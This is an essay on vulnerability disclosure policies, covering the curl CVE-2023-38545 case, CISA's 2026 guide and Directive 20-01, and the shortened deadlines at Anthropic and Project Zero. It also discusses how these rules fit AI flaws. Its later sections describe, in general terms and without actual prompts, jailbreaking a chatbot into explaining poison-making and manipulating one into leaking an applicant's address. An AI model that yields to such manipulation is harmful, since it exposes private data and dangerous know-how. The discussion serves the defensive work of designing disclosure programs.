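# Vulnerability disclosure policies for third-party hackers, and their extension to AI safety research

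## What a vulnerability disclosure policy is and why AI raises a question

A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) is a set of rules that an organization publishes for outsiders who look for security weaknesses in its systems and want to report them. It covers which systems they may test, which tests are allowed, where to send a report, when a finding may become public and what legal protection they have. These outsiders are called hackers, finders or security researchers, among other names. A third-party researcher is anyone who tests a system and is neither an employee nor a contractor of its developer. Many companies and open-source projects choose to have a VDP. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), requires civilian agencies of the US government to have one.

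In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading what should be private, changing what should not be changed, or knocking the system out of service. Coordinated disclosure is the practice of telling the responsible party about a vulnerability first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed time. The practice developed to handle programming mistakes, but much of what goes wrong with generative AI is not a programming mistake. A chatbot can insult people, favor one group over another or state falsehoods even when its code runs as intended, and it is unclear how far rules written for programming mistakes can govern reports of such behavior.

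### One bug from discovery to publication

curl is a free program and code library that other software uses to move data over networks. Stenberg (2023), in *How I made a heap overflow in curl*, put the number of installed copies at over twenty billion. Daniel Stenberg is the maintainer who made the mistake. In February 2020 he rewrote the function that connects curl to a SOCKS5 proxy, a middleman server that passes traffic along. The SOCKS5 protocol leaves room for a destination name of at most 255 bytes, so when a name was longer, curl was to look up the address itself and send the proxy only the address. But the new function ran again each time more data arrived, and each run reset the variable that recorded this choice. With a slow proxy, the choice got lost halfway, and curl copied the whole long name into a block of memory that could be too small for it. The surplus then overwrote the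 neighboring memory. An attacker with a web server could bring this about by redirecting curl to an address with an absurdly long name.

The mistake was in the code for 1,315 days, and the automatic code checkers that the project ran repeatedly never flagged it. According to curl's advisory, *CVE-2023-38545 SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023), Jay Satiro found the bug, reported it on September 30, 2023, and wrote the fix. The number in the title comes from the CVE project, which keeps a shared catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. On October 3, the curl project told the people who package software for open-source operating systems, so they could prepare their own updates. On October 11, it released version 8.4.0, in which curl returns an error when the name is too long, and published the advisory with the cause, the affected versions and some workarounds for anyone who could not upgrade.

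The eleven days between report and publication were an embargo, a period in which the people who know of a finding keep it from the public so that someone can fix it. A patch at Red Hat, a Linux company, became publicly visible a few hours before the embargo ended, and Red Hat apologized. Publishing the advisory led another researcher, RyotaK, to notify the project of another way to abuse the same mistake, which worked even where the block of memory was large enough.

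In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) counted almost 600 reports to curl over six years, of which only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities. The curl team had confirmed about eighty vulnerabilities in the last five or so years and rated two of them above medium severity. Seven experienced maintainers handled triage, which means sorting reports by validity, severity and owner.

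Satiro received $4,660, then the largest bounty ever paid for a curl bug. The payment came from a bug bounty, a program that pays for valid reports. A VDP does not have to include one. curl's current policy offers no reward, though the team still handles serious bugs privately until a release contains the fix. HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* names payment as the main difference between bug bounties and VDPs. Without a bounty, a finder typically gets thanks and public credit.

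In a penetration test, an organization hires particular people to attack a particular system, and the contract gives them permission. A VDP is open to anyone on the internet, according to Bugcrowd's *Ultimate Guide to Vulnerability Disclosure* (2023). (HackerOne and Bugcrowd both sell disclosure services, but these definitions are not controversial.) The difference is legal as much as financial, because a volunteer has no contract to point to, only the policy. HackerOne warns that many countries define illegal hacking so broadly that a person can get into trouble merely for reporting a weakness found by accident.

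### Secrecy, full disclosure and the 45-day compromise

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a vulnerability quietly told the vendor and did nothing more. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted the internet. APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center* describes a post-mortem meeting, after which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, formed the Computer Emergency Response Team. The team's coordination center, CERT/CC, became the first important coordinator, a body that passes reports between finders and all the vendors concerned.

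CERT/CC checked reports, alerted vendors and published the details only once there was a fix. Schneier (2001) wrote in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, and some vulnerabilities went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. In frustration, members of a "full disclosure" movement began posting vulnerabilities on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with working attack code (an exploit), and the bad press pushed vendors to act.

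As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) said that from October 9, 2000 it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the vulnerability, and later if the fix required changing an established standard or the core of an operating system. It would never distribute exploits. CERT/CC explained that when nobody disclosed responsibly, finders often felt they had no choice but to go public to coerce the vendor.

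The argument resumed a year later, after five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had done damage around the world. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response center, blamed researchers who had published step-by-step attack instructions (Culp, 2001). His best evidence was that the worms used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical code. He added that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works.

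Bruce Schneier answered the next month. He described the danger from a vulnerability as a curve over time. The curve rises as more people learn of the weakness, jumps when someone writes an exploit that unskilled people can run, and falls after the patch, though never to zero because many people do not install it. He judged the danger by the whole area under the curve, which he called the window of exposure. Secrecy keeps the curve low for a while but lets it continue for years, while publication raises it sharply but cuts it short if the vendor reacts. He also argued that reports needed detail, because vendors dismissed vague ones as theoretical and only demonstration code could show that a patch worked.

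Culp's evidence is sound but limited, and it bears much more on publishing exploits than on setting deadlines. By his own account, patches for these weaknesses had been available long before the worms, some for as much as a year, so a longer embargo would have made no difference. Schneier's claim that publicity had reformed the industry rests on his experience of it, with no figures. The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted the vendor to be told first, and both thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. They disagreed about how much detail to publish, and whether a researcher could set a publication date and keep to it if the vendor did nothing.

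International standards later formalized the compromise. ISO/IEC (2014), published jointly by two international standards bodies, was the first edition of standard 29147, on vulnerability disclosure. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes remedies. A companion standard, 30111, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers the vendor's internal work, from investigation to the finished fix. A draft of the next edition of 30111, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, names both subjects in its title. Standard 29147 requires only one specific element in a policy, a preferred contact mechanism, and treats legal matters and the disclosure timeline as optional. A vendor can therefore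 follow it without naming a disclosure date, which is what Culp and Schneier were arguing about.

### Four assumptions and four findings

The curl case went smoothly because four things were true of it, and coordinated disclosure generally takes them for granted.

One vendor was responsible for fixing the defect. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by CISA and four partner agencies, borrows a definition of the supplier as the party "typically responsible for and capable of" investigating reports and developing fixes. The defect was reproducible, so the project could confirm it, repair it and add a test for it. A patch was possible, and it changed only one behavior of the program. An attacker stood to gain from early publication, which is the only good reason to withhold the information from users for even eleven days.

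Ordinary software already strains all of these assumptions. The curl bug appeared only when the proxy was slow enough. Many other products contain the curl library, and each needs its own update. CERT/CC allowed from the start for repairs that take longer than 45 days, and CISA and its partners caution that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same weakness on their own. So a strained assumption does not by itself show that disclosure has stopped working.

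Now suppose that a retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model rented from an AI developer, and that an outsider turns up with four findings:

- The chatbot gives one customer another customer's home address.
- A certain prompt gets it to explain how to make a poison, which its safeguards are there to refuse. Such a prompt is a jailbreak.
- It offers smaller refunds to customers with foreign-sounding names.
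- It describes, with complete confidence, a returns policy that the retailer does not have.

The address is plainly a breach of confidentiality. For the other three the field has a wider word, "flaw", whose exact definition is in dispute. In the broad sense a flaw is any condition or behavior of an AI system that makes it possible to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. (An incident is an event in which harm or a violation has already happened, such as a real customer receiving a real address.)

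| Finding | One responsible vendor? | Reproducible? | Patch possible? | Does early publication help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked address | Yes, if the retailer's database is at fault | Usually | Yes for a database error, doubtful for memorized data | Yes |
| Jailbreak | Often not | Some of the time | In part | Yes, at once |
| Biased refunds | Unclear | Only over many cases | Uncertain | Hardly |
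| Invented policy | Unclear | Often not | Not for falsehoods in general | Rarely |

How to handle the leaked address depends on the cause. If the retailer set the database permissions wrongly, this is an ordinary vulnerability exposed through a chatbot, and the existing procedure fits. If the model learned the address during training and now repeats it, the developer holds the data, and removing it may mean training the model again. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that developers offer most consumer models only as an online service, in which users cannot see the version. After a repair, nobody outside can reproduce the problem or easily show that it existed.

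The fourth assumption holds fully for a jailbreak, perhaps even more clearly than for curl, because the prompt is itself the exploit. A researcher who publishes it as proof also gives a working attack to anyone who can paste text. The assumption of a single vendor fits least well. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observe that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* reduces coordinated disclosure to two questions that a finder keeps asking until nobody is left to tell: what to do with the information, and who else to tell. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is hard to say when everyone who should be told has been. A patch may not fix the flaw either, since a filter that stops one wording may let the next one through.

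The refunds are harder to prove. One low offer proves nothing, so a persuasive report needs many comparable conversations in which only the name differs. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's output to include how often the bad output appears. Even then, as Cattell and colleagues point out, the report may rest on a skewed sample, or the vendor may dismiss a sound report by claiming that the system performs within its normal limits, which outsiders cannot check. The case for an embargo also looks weak here, because publication would not help an attacker, and customers who are losing money could act on the news today. The vendor might still deserve some time to check the numbers, but that probably justifies a shorter delay.

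The invented returns policy is the kind of mistake everyone expects language models to make sometimes. Cattell and colleagues compare such mistakes to those of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and thousands of missed emails may require only new training data, but a simple method for getting past the filter is worth knowing. By that standard, a single false answer hardly counts as a finding. A question that produces the same false answer every time might count, as might a falsehood too dangerous for the developer to accept even once. They think the line has to be drawn case by case.

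Software security institutions have handled a few such borderline cases, with inconsistent results. Cattell and colleagues cite a weakness in a system from Proofpoint, a security company, that could let attackers copy its machine-learning model using the scores it gave to messages. That weakness received a CVE number. The firm Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in Cylance's malware detector, which also relied on machine learning. CERT issued a public note on it, but it never received a CVE number. Both products are meant to keep attackers out, so a way around them is at least recognizably a security matter, but no one can confidently say the same of the refunds or the returns policy.

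## The 2026 government guide to disclosure programs, clause by clause

On July 15, 2026, five cybersecurity bodies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a twelve-page guide for companies that want outsiders to report vulnerabilities. It is the closest thing to an official list of what belongs in a VDP. The US National Security Agency, one of the five, urged companies in its announcement to adapt their programs to new technologies (NSA, 2026), but the guide itself does not discuss AI.

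The guide is voluntary, whereas CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, dated September 2, 2020, is compulsory for US civilian agencies. The directive is accompanied by CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which an agency can turn into a policy by filling in its name and systems. The template is a better example of a full policy's wording because the guide has sample wording for only one clause.

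### Scope, forbidden tests and the duty to stop

A policy's rules of engagement cover which tests a researcher may run, which are off limits and when to stop. They start with scope, the list of systems open to testing. The template lists website names, with a wildcard symbol where the agency wants to include every subdomain. Without such a list, researchers have to guess whether the permission covers a given server, and testing one it doesn't cover may be a crime.

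In the guide, CISA and its partners recommend the widest possible scope. Attackers ignore boundaries, so limiting scope to certain network addresses restricts only honest researchers. Under the directive, each agency had to include at least one live system by March 1, 2021, add at least one more every 90 days, and cover every system reachable from the internet by September 2, 2022, including those it had put online by accident. CISA also warned agencies against removing systems from scope, because a researcher who had relied on the earlier policy might then fear prosecution.

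An agency cannot give permission to attack somebody else's computers. CISA's rule of thumb is to ask who would have to fix a vulnerability in the system. If a vendor would, the system has to stay out of scope unless the vendor consents. CISA's *Guide to Vulnerability Reporting* gives the same advice and recommends naming the excluded systems clearly.

The template next forbids denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical break-ins and social engineering (tricking people, for instance with fake emails). The guide suggests a longer list of prohibitions, including malware, brute-force password guessing, copying or changing data, and "repeatedly accessing the system". These limits are meant to keep tests from causing the damage they are supposed to prevent. But the list conflicts with the guide's own advice that researchers should be free to imitate real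 attackers, who often guess passwords and fool employees. Taken literally, the ban on repeated access would also rule out almost any test of a website. A company that copies the list should drop that item or explain it.

Both the guide and the template allow researchers to exploit a vulnerability only as far as needed to confirm that it exists. Under the template, they may not use it to take data, establish persistent access or move on to other systems.

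Under the template, researchers who have confirmed a vulnerability or come across any sensitive data must also "stop your test, notify us immediately" and show the data to nobody else. Sensitive data includes personal and financial information and anyone's trade secrets. The clause protects the people whose information is in the database, who never agreed to a test. Without it, a researcher acting in good faith might cause a data breach by downloading a thousand records to prove they were exposed.

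The 2026 guide has no such clause, although its list of forbidden acts includes copying data. The directive requires an agency's policy to forbid researchers from passing personal information to third parties, though a footnote lets them send the agency a screenshot containing some. The full duty to stop appears only in the template, which agencies are free to edit. A company working from the guide alone would have to write the clause itself.

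### Getting a report to the right person

A policy must specify where to send reports. The template offers a web form and an email address, and the guide adds a coordinator as an option. The guide also recommends security.txt, a text file at a standard location on a website that lists contact details in a form both people and programs can read. Edwin Foudil and Yakov Shafranovich wrote the specification, RFC 9116, in 2022. The directive doesn't require the file, but agencies must publish their policy at a fixed path on their main website and monitor a security contact for each of their .gov domains.

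CISA told agencies in 2020 that reporting a vulnerability ought to be easier than tweeting about it. Six years later, its own reporting process fell short of that standard. Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked passwords and keys, found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a code repository that was public for six months. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine notification emails went unanswered. Valadon tried a contractor, then CISA's vulnerability platform, and finally a reporter. CISA learned of the leak when the reporter asked about it on May 15, 2026. In its own review, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), CISA conceded that its channels "were not well defined". The platform was for vulnerabilities that affect the wider community, while Valadon was reporting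 a leak at CISA itself.

The guide came out six days after that review. It recommends keeping vulnerability reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally leak them. Help Net Security interprets this advice as based on CISA's own failure, which I doubt for two reasons.

The guide cites some web sources that were consulted by December 10, 2025, five months before CISA heard of the leak, and Valadon's case didn't involve a customer support desk. But the case shows how a missing contact address can lead a finder to go to the press.

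A finder who gets no answer can also turn to a coordinator. Since 2020, many finders have used VINCE, a reporting system that CERT/CC hosted and CISA sponsored. On September 17, 2026, CISA replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

Policies also describe what a report should contain, so that triage staff do not have to write back for basic details. The template asks for the vulnerability's location, its potential impact and the steps to reproduce it, preferably in English. The guide suggests stating both the minimum and the ideal, which is a short write-up with the smallest working demonstration. The template also asks researchers not to send large numbers of poor reports, which have been a problem for the curl team.

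The directive is stricter than the guide on anonymity. In the guide, CISA and its partners suggest that companies consider anonymous reports, while the directive requires federal agencies to accept them and say so in their policies. Agencies may ask finders for contact details but may not require them. CISA adds that an agency should never try to identify someone who reported in good faith. The drawback is that the agency cannot ask an unknown finder questions or tell them what happened.

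An agency also may not restrict testing to US citizens or to people it has vetted. CISA reasons that anyone in the world can already attack a public website, so a restriction would keep out only those who follow rules. Federal employees and contractors may report too, even about their own agency. The guide likewise advises against conditions such as nationality or age, except for parties under government sanctions.

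### Replies, publication and the legal promise

The guide suggests acknowledging a report within, for example, two or three business days. For federal agencies, CISA recommends at most three business days for the acknowledgement, seven days for a first assessment and 90 days for a fix. Agencies must set and track targets, but these are not deadlines for repair. CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) gives as one reason that deadlines might lead to rushed fixes. Agencies must regularly submit figures, including the number of valid reports and the median age of those still open.

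A newer order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, does set repair deadlines. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, agencies must fix the most dangerous cases within three days. The order relies on the CVE database and a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already use, so it probably doesn't cover a newly found bug in an agency's own website.

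When an organization stays silent, the finder may conclude that nobody is fixing the flaw and publish it. CISA cites a survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency, in which more than nine in ten researchers wanted some deadline for repairs. Of those who expected a timeline, only 18% thought vendors should keep to it regardless of circumstances. CISA concludes that regular, honest updates matter more than a particular date. That seems right, but what researchers say they want in a survey is weak evidence of what they will do after a vendor has spent three months explaining delays.

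In the template's publication clause, the company asks the finder to give it "a reasonable amount of time to resolve the issue" before publishing. CISA notes that many researchers consider 45 to 90 days appropriate and that longer periods start to look unreasonable, though organizations still differ over the right period. Under the guide, companies can choose a fixed period, a minimum, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation. The guide also warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

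Federal agencies have little power to stop a finder from publishing. Under the directive they may not restrict publication "except for a request for a reasonably time-limited response period", and CISA tells them not to limit it at all once they have fixed the vulnerability. It is a little unclear how binding the request is. CISA's guidance on the directive says that agencies may "require" a waiting period, and the template includes waiting in its definition of research, so a person who publishes early might lose the policy's protection. For companies, the guide advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements, including those in the terms of outside bounty platforms.

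Agencies also may not put reports from the public through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it for its own use. Otherwise, someone who reported a vulnerability to get it fixed might end up helping a spy agency exploit it.

The guide supplies wording for only one clause, the legal promise, and that wording is almost identical to the template's. The organization promises that if a researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy, it "will consider your research to be authorized", will not pursue legal action, and will make the authorization known if a third party does. The U.S. Department of Justice, in its own framework for disclosure programs, explains that clearly describing authorized conduct makes a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, much less likely.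 Without the promise, some finders will not report what they find. But under the directive the agency itself judges whether an effort was in good faith, and how far the promise protects anyone in court is a separate question.

Credit is simpler. Publicly thanking finders costs no money and encourages them to report again, but some want to stay anonymous, so federal agencies must get explicit permission before naming anyone.

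### Advisories and CVE records

The guide warns against the silent fix, in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability but leaves it out of the release notes. Customers then have no particular reason to install the update, and many will not. The vendor should instead publish an advisory that gives the affected versions, the cause, the remedy and whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability. The advisory should be free to read without a login and in a standard format that software can process.

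The advisory should also carry a CVE identifier, like the one for the curl bug. The CVE record uses standard terms to describe the type of mistake that caused the vulnerability and its severity, which is given as a score along with the ratings used to calculate it. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, and the guide encourages vendors to become one. It also asks vendors to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their own staff find, which would otherwise be easy to fix without telling the public.

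A CVE record is only useful if someone fills it in properly. In September, Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that the number of CVEs was surging and that CISA had published a plan to improve the data. Outside experts were skeptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure any improvement.

### Who owes what to whom

CISA reminds agencies that anyone who knows of a vulnerability can publish it at any time, without notice. The researcher's duties are therefore best understood as conditions of the legal promise: exploit as little as possible, stop when the policy requires it, keep personal data private and allow time for a fix. The organization, in turn, commits to authorizing the research, answering the report, explaining its progress and not taking legal action against the researcher. CISA can check whether a federal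 agency keeps these commitments, but if a company that has merely followed the guide breaks them, the researcher can do little except complain or publish.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* marks each duty as MUST, SHOULD or MAY. For instance, reporters must obey applicable laws and should try to work with the vendor before publishing. CISA's template distinguishes duties less carefully. Its definition of research lists "do not submit a high volume of low-quality reports" alongside the ban on stealing data, so a nervous reader cannot tell whether they would lose their protection for submitting a few bad reports.

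| Subject | Joint guide (2026) | Directive 20-01 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Advice to software makers and online services | Compulsory for US civilian agencies |
| Scope | As wide as possible | All internet-accessible systems, if any vendor involved consents |
| Who may report | Anyone, except some parties under sanctions | Anyone |
| Anonymous reports | Worth considering | Agencies must accept them |
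| Personal data | No copying of data | No sharing with third parties; the template adds a duty to stop |
| Acknowledgement | Two or three business days, as an example | Agency sets a target; CISA recommends three business days at most |
| Fix | Company sets a time frame | Agency sets a target; CISA recommends 90 days at most |
| Limits on publication | Negotiable embargo, no blanket non-disclosure agreements | Only a reasonable, time-limited delay |
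| CVE records | For vulnerabilities in products, whoever finds them | No requirement |

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a federal agency that sells fishing permits through a website has adopted the template as its policy. Dana, an applicant, notices that the address of her application page ends in her application number, and she wonders what would happen if she changed the number.

Dana first reads the policy. The permit site is in scope, and the list of forbidden tests does not cover editing a web address. The most careful method would be to open a second account and try to reach an application in one of her accounts from the other, but Dana does not think of that. She changes the last digit of the web address, and the page shows a stranger's name, birth date and home address.

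Dana now has to stop, both because she has confirmed the vulnerability and because she is looking at personal data. She doesn't try any more numbers, even though showing that every application is open would make a stronger report, because the agency can work out the extent of the problem from its own code and logs. She takes one screenshot for the agency, closes the page and shows the picture to nobody else.

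Dana sends the report through the web form the same day, giving the page's location, the likely harm and three steps to reproduce the vulnerability. She signs with a pseudonym and includes an email address so the agency can reply. The agency acknowledges the report within three business days and confirms the vulnerability within a week. It must also check whether anyone exploited the vulnerability before and, if so, treat that as a breach. Dana's own visit does not count toward the damage because she complied with the policy.

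The agency then finds that the fault is in a commercial package for online forms, which other agencies also use. Strictly, the template directs reports of vulnerabilities in vendors' systems to the vendor, but Dana still acted in good faith, because she tested a site on the list and could not see whose code it ran. The agency has to tell CISA immediately. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA tries to coordinate with the vendor and the finder so that all three disclose at the same time. This may take longer than a repair at one agency, and Dana agrees to wait.

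The vendor finishes a fix, and Dana checks that it works. The vendor publishes an advisory with a CVE identifier and thanks her under her pseudonym, with her permission. She then writes up the discovery on her blog, without the screenshot. If the mistake had been in the agency's own code, it would probably not have received a CVE record, because nobody else would have needed to update anything.

### The same policy applied to a chatbot

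The following year, the agency adds a chatbot to the permit site, using a model rented from an AI developer, and leaves the policy unchanged. Much of the policy still works. Dana can find the reporting form, stay anonymous, expect an answer in three business days and receive credit, because none of this depends on what she tested.

The first problem is in the scope clause. The chat window is on a listed website, but it sends Dana's messages to a model on the developer's servers, and she cannot test one without the other. CISA's question about who would fix a vulnerability has no single answer here, because the agency wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose which records it can read, while the developer trained the model. Dana may not know which of them caused a bad answer until long after the test. The directive requires the agency to bring every new public system into scope but forbids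 it to include one whose vendor has not agreed to testing, so Dana may test the chatbot only if the developer agrees.

The list of forbidden tests is also a problem. Dana might try to get another applicant's address by telling the chatbot a sad story about a lost relative. The ban on social engineering shouldn't apply, since the term normally means deceiving a person. But the template also forbids "any other non-technical vulnerability testing". Read strictly, that bans telling the chatbot a made-up story, which is one of the most obvious ways to test it. Adding a sentence that allows researchers to try to manipulate the chatbot but not the staff would fix this.

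Suppose the story works and the chatbot produces a name and an address. Dana cannot tell whether they come from a real application or the model made them up, and the template requires her to stop either way. That is the safer rule, but it leaves her with a weaker report than the one about the website, and the agency has to check whether the details are real. If the chatbot instead explains how to make a poison, the rule on sensitive data does not apply. Its list covers personal, financial and proprietary information, and a poison recipe from public sources is none of these. The clause also does not stop Dana from posting the recipe. An agency that rents a general-purpose model should add dangerous instructions to the list.

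Changing one digit was enough to demonstrate the website's vulnerability, but Dana might need several hundred conversations to show that the chatbot gives worse advice to applicants with foreign-sounding names. Under the template, she must stop once she has established that a vulnerability exists, which is workable if she can say in advance how many conversations that would take. The guide's suggested ban on repeated access would forbid the test. A policy for chatbots could instead set a daily message limit and call for reports to include the full conversations, their dates and the number of failed attempts.

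CVE records also fit poorly. An advisory is supposed to list the affected versions, but the agency may not know them for a model it rents. Even if it does, its applicants have nothing to install.

The word "vulnerability" is a deeper problem. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites US law, which defines a security vulnerability as anything that could help with "the defeat of a security control". A prompt that extracts a stranger's application clearly qualifies. The poison recipe qualifies only if the model's refusal to give it counts as a security control, which is arguable. Bad advice for people with foreign names defeats no control and needs no attacker. Since the template authorizes "security research", Dana could run her several hundred conversations carefully, report them privately and still find that the agency had never given her permission. To fix this, the agency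 would have to write down which kinds of behavior, beyond security, it wants outsiders to look for, rather than just add a few more forbidden tests or website names.

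## Anthropic's cut in disclosure deadlines from 90 to 30 days

According to CISA, the customary wait before publishing a vulnerability is 45 to 90 days. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that it would go below that range. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives vendors 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a bug of high or critical severity (the top two of the four usual grades), and 45 days for any other bug.

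The policy covers bugs that Anthropic discovers in software other people maintain, and the "vendor" may be a single volunteer. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that faults outsiders find in Anthropic's own systems generally fall under a separate policy, so the 30-day deadline does not bind Anthropic when somebody reports a flaw in Claude.

### One report under the old and new dates

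Suppose Anthropic reports a bug to an open-source project on January 1, 2027, the day the new rules take effect. The table compares what would happen under the new rules and the old ones. The old values come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

| Event | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replies, so Anthropic aims to bring in a coordinator | 30 days: January 31 | 15 days: January 16 |
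| Deadline for a high or critical bug | 90 days: April 1 | 30 days: January 31 |
| Deadline for any other bug | 90 days: April 1 | 45 days: February 15 |
| Deadline if attackers already exploit the bug | 7 days: January 8 | 7 days: January 8 |
| Full technical details, if the project releases a patch on January 21 | 45 days after the patch: March 7 | 30 days after the patch: February 20 |

A report sent one day earlier, on December 31, would keep the old deadline and stay private until March 31.

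If the project patches the bug in 20 days, the new rules make little difference, except that the full details come out about two weeks sooner. If a serious bug takes 60 days to patch, until March 2, the project would have met the old deadline with a month to spare. But the new rules let Anthropic publish on January 31, which gives attackers 30 days to use the information before anyone can install a fix. A project that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, which would shorten the gap to 16 days.

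Anthropic's policy does not make it entirely clear how much attackers would learn on January 31. Anthropic aims to share "details publicly with defenders" at the deadline or when a patch appears, whichever comes first. It also waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes "full technical details". VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, quoted the same two clauses from the old policy and thought they contradicted each other. They are compatible if the first release is only a summary, and Anthropic's practice suggests that it is. On the public dashboard described by Anthropic (2026), an undisclosed finding appears only as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details, which lets anyone check later that Anthropic did not change them. When the window closes, Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of bug. But the 30-day wait begins with a patch, and the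 policy does not specify how much Anthropic will publish if there isn't one.

Anthropic will negotiate a separate timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for bugs that require a change to a specification or an RFC (one of the documents that define internet protocols). If the same mistake affects many projects, it aims to tell all the maintainers before it publishes. A maintainer who is working on an actively exploited bug may get another seven days. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's models to scan open-source code for maintainers who sign up. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings.

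When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. The rating used to have no effect on the deadline. Now a maintainer who rates a bug medium instead of high gains 15 days, which is a small incentive to underrate it.

Anthropic has also been slow to enforce its existing deadline. When it announced the change, it still had unpublished reports of high- and critical-severity bugs that were more than 90 days old, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. It may be slow to enforce the new deadline too.

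### Where 45, 90 and 30 days came from

A finder has little power over a vendor except to publish the vulnerability. If the finder announces a deadline in advance, the vendor knows when to expect publication, and the finder doesn't have to decide case by case whether a company has been slow enough to deserve exposure. Neither CERT/CC's 45-day deadline nor the later ones came from a calculation.

The 90-day deadline is well known largely because of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. In 2020, under a rule it called "Full 90", the team published every report on day 90, even if the vendor had patched the bug much earlier. In 2021 it switched to "90+30" (Willis, 2021). If a vendor patched in time, the team waited 30 days after the patch to publish the technical details, so that users could install the update. In two examples from Project Zero's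 *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. A vendor that missed the deadline did not get the extra 30 days unless it could finish the patch within a 14-day grace period.

In 2025, Project Zero turned to another delay, the upstream patch gap, in which one company has fixed a piece of code but other companies still sell products containing the old version. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a bug. A phone maker that uses the affected component then knows that a fix is coming. Attackers also learn which product to examine, but not where the bug is.

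On November 13, 2026, three days before Anthropic's announcement, Project Zero went back to Full 90. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, also said the deadline would drop to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. She argued that attackers with AI tools can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month protects nobody and creates "a false sense of secrecy".

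Full 90 favors vendors that patch quickly, because their users get longer to update before the details are published. If a vendor patched on day 10, the details came out on day 40 under 90+30, but now come out on day 90. A vendor that patches on day 83 loses 23 days, because the details come out on day 90 instead of day 113. The advantage for fast vendors will shrink as the period falls to 30 days.

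Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* compares Anthropic's rules with Project Zero's. Anthropic will reach 30 days a year before Project Zero, but only for serious bugs. Silvanovich rejects deadlines that vary with severity because severity affects how much damage attackers can do with a bug, not how likely they are to find it. That is true, but the risk to users depends on both, and a maintainer with ten reports and one free weekend has good reason to start with the worst. A better argument for a single deadline may be that it prevents disputes over how severe a bug is. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich wants a policy that software can apply automatically.

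Anthropic also still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, so that users can update first, a protection Silvanovich considers obsolete. If she is right about how fast attackers can read a patch, the wait achieves little. But not every attacker has the best tools, and Silvanovich calls instant exploitation a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of what attackers do.

Google has gone further toward openness with the reports it receives. According to its *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish any report submitted to its main bug bounty on or after December 1, 2026 that earns at least $10,000, except for some that involve unreleased products. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after the reward. The researcher can remain anonymous and propose edits. Because the waiting period starts only after the fix, it doesn't pressure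 Google to fix bugs faster. Google wants other researchers and their AI agents to learn from good reports.

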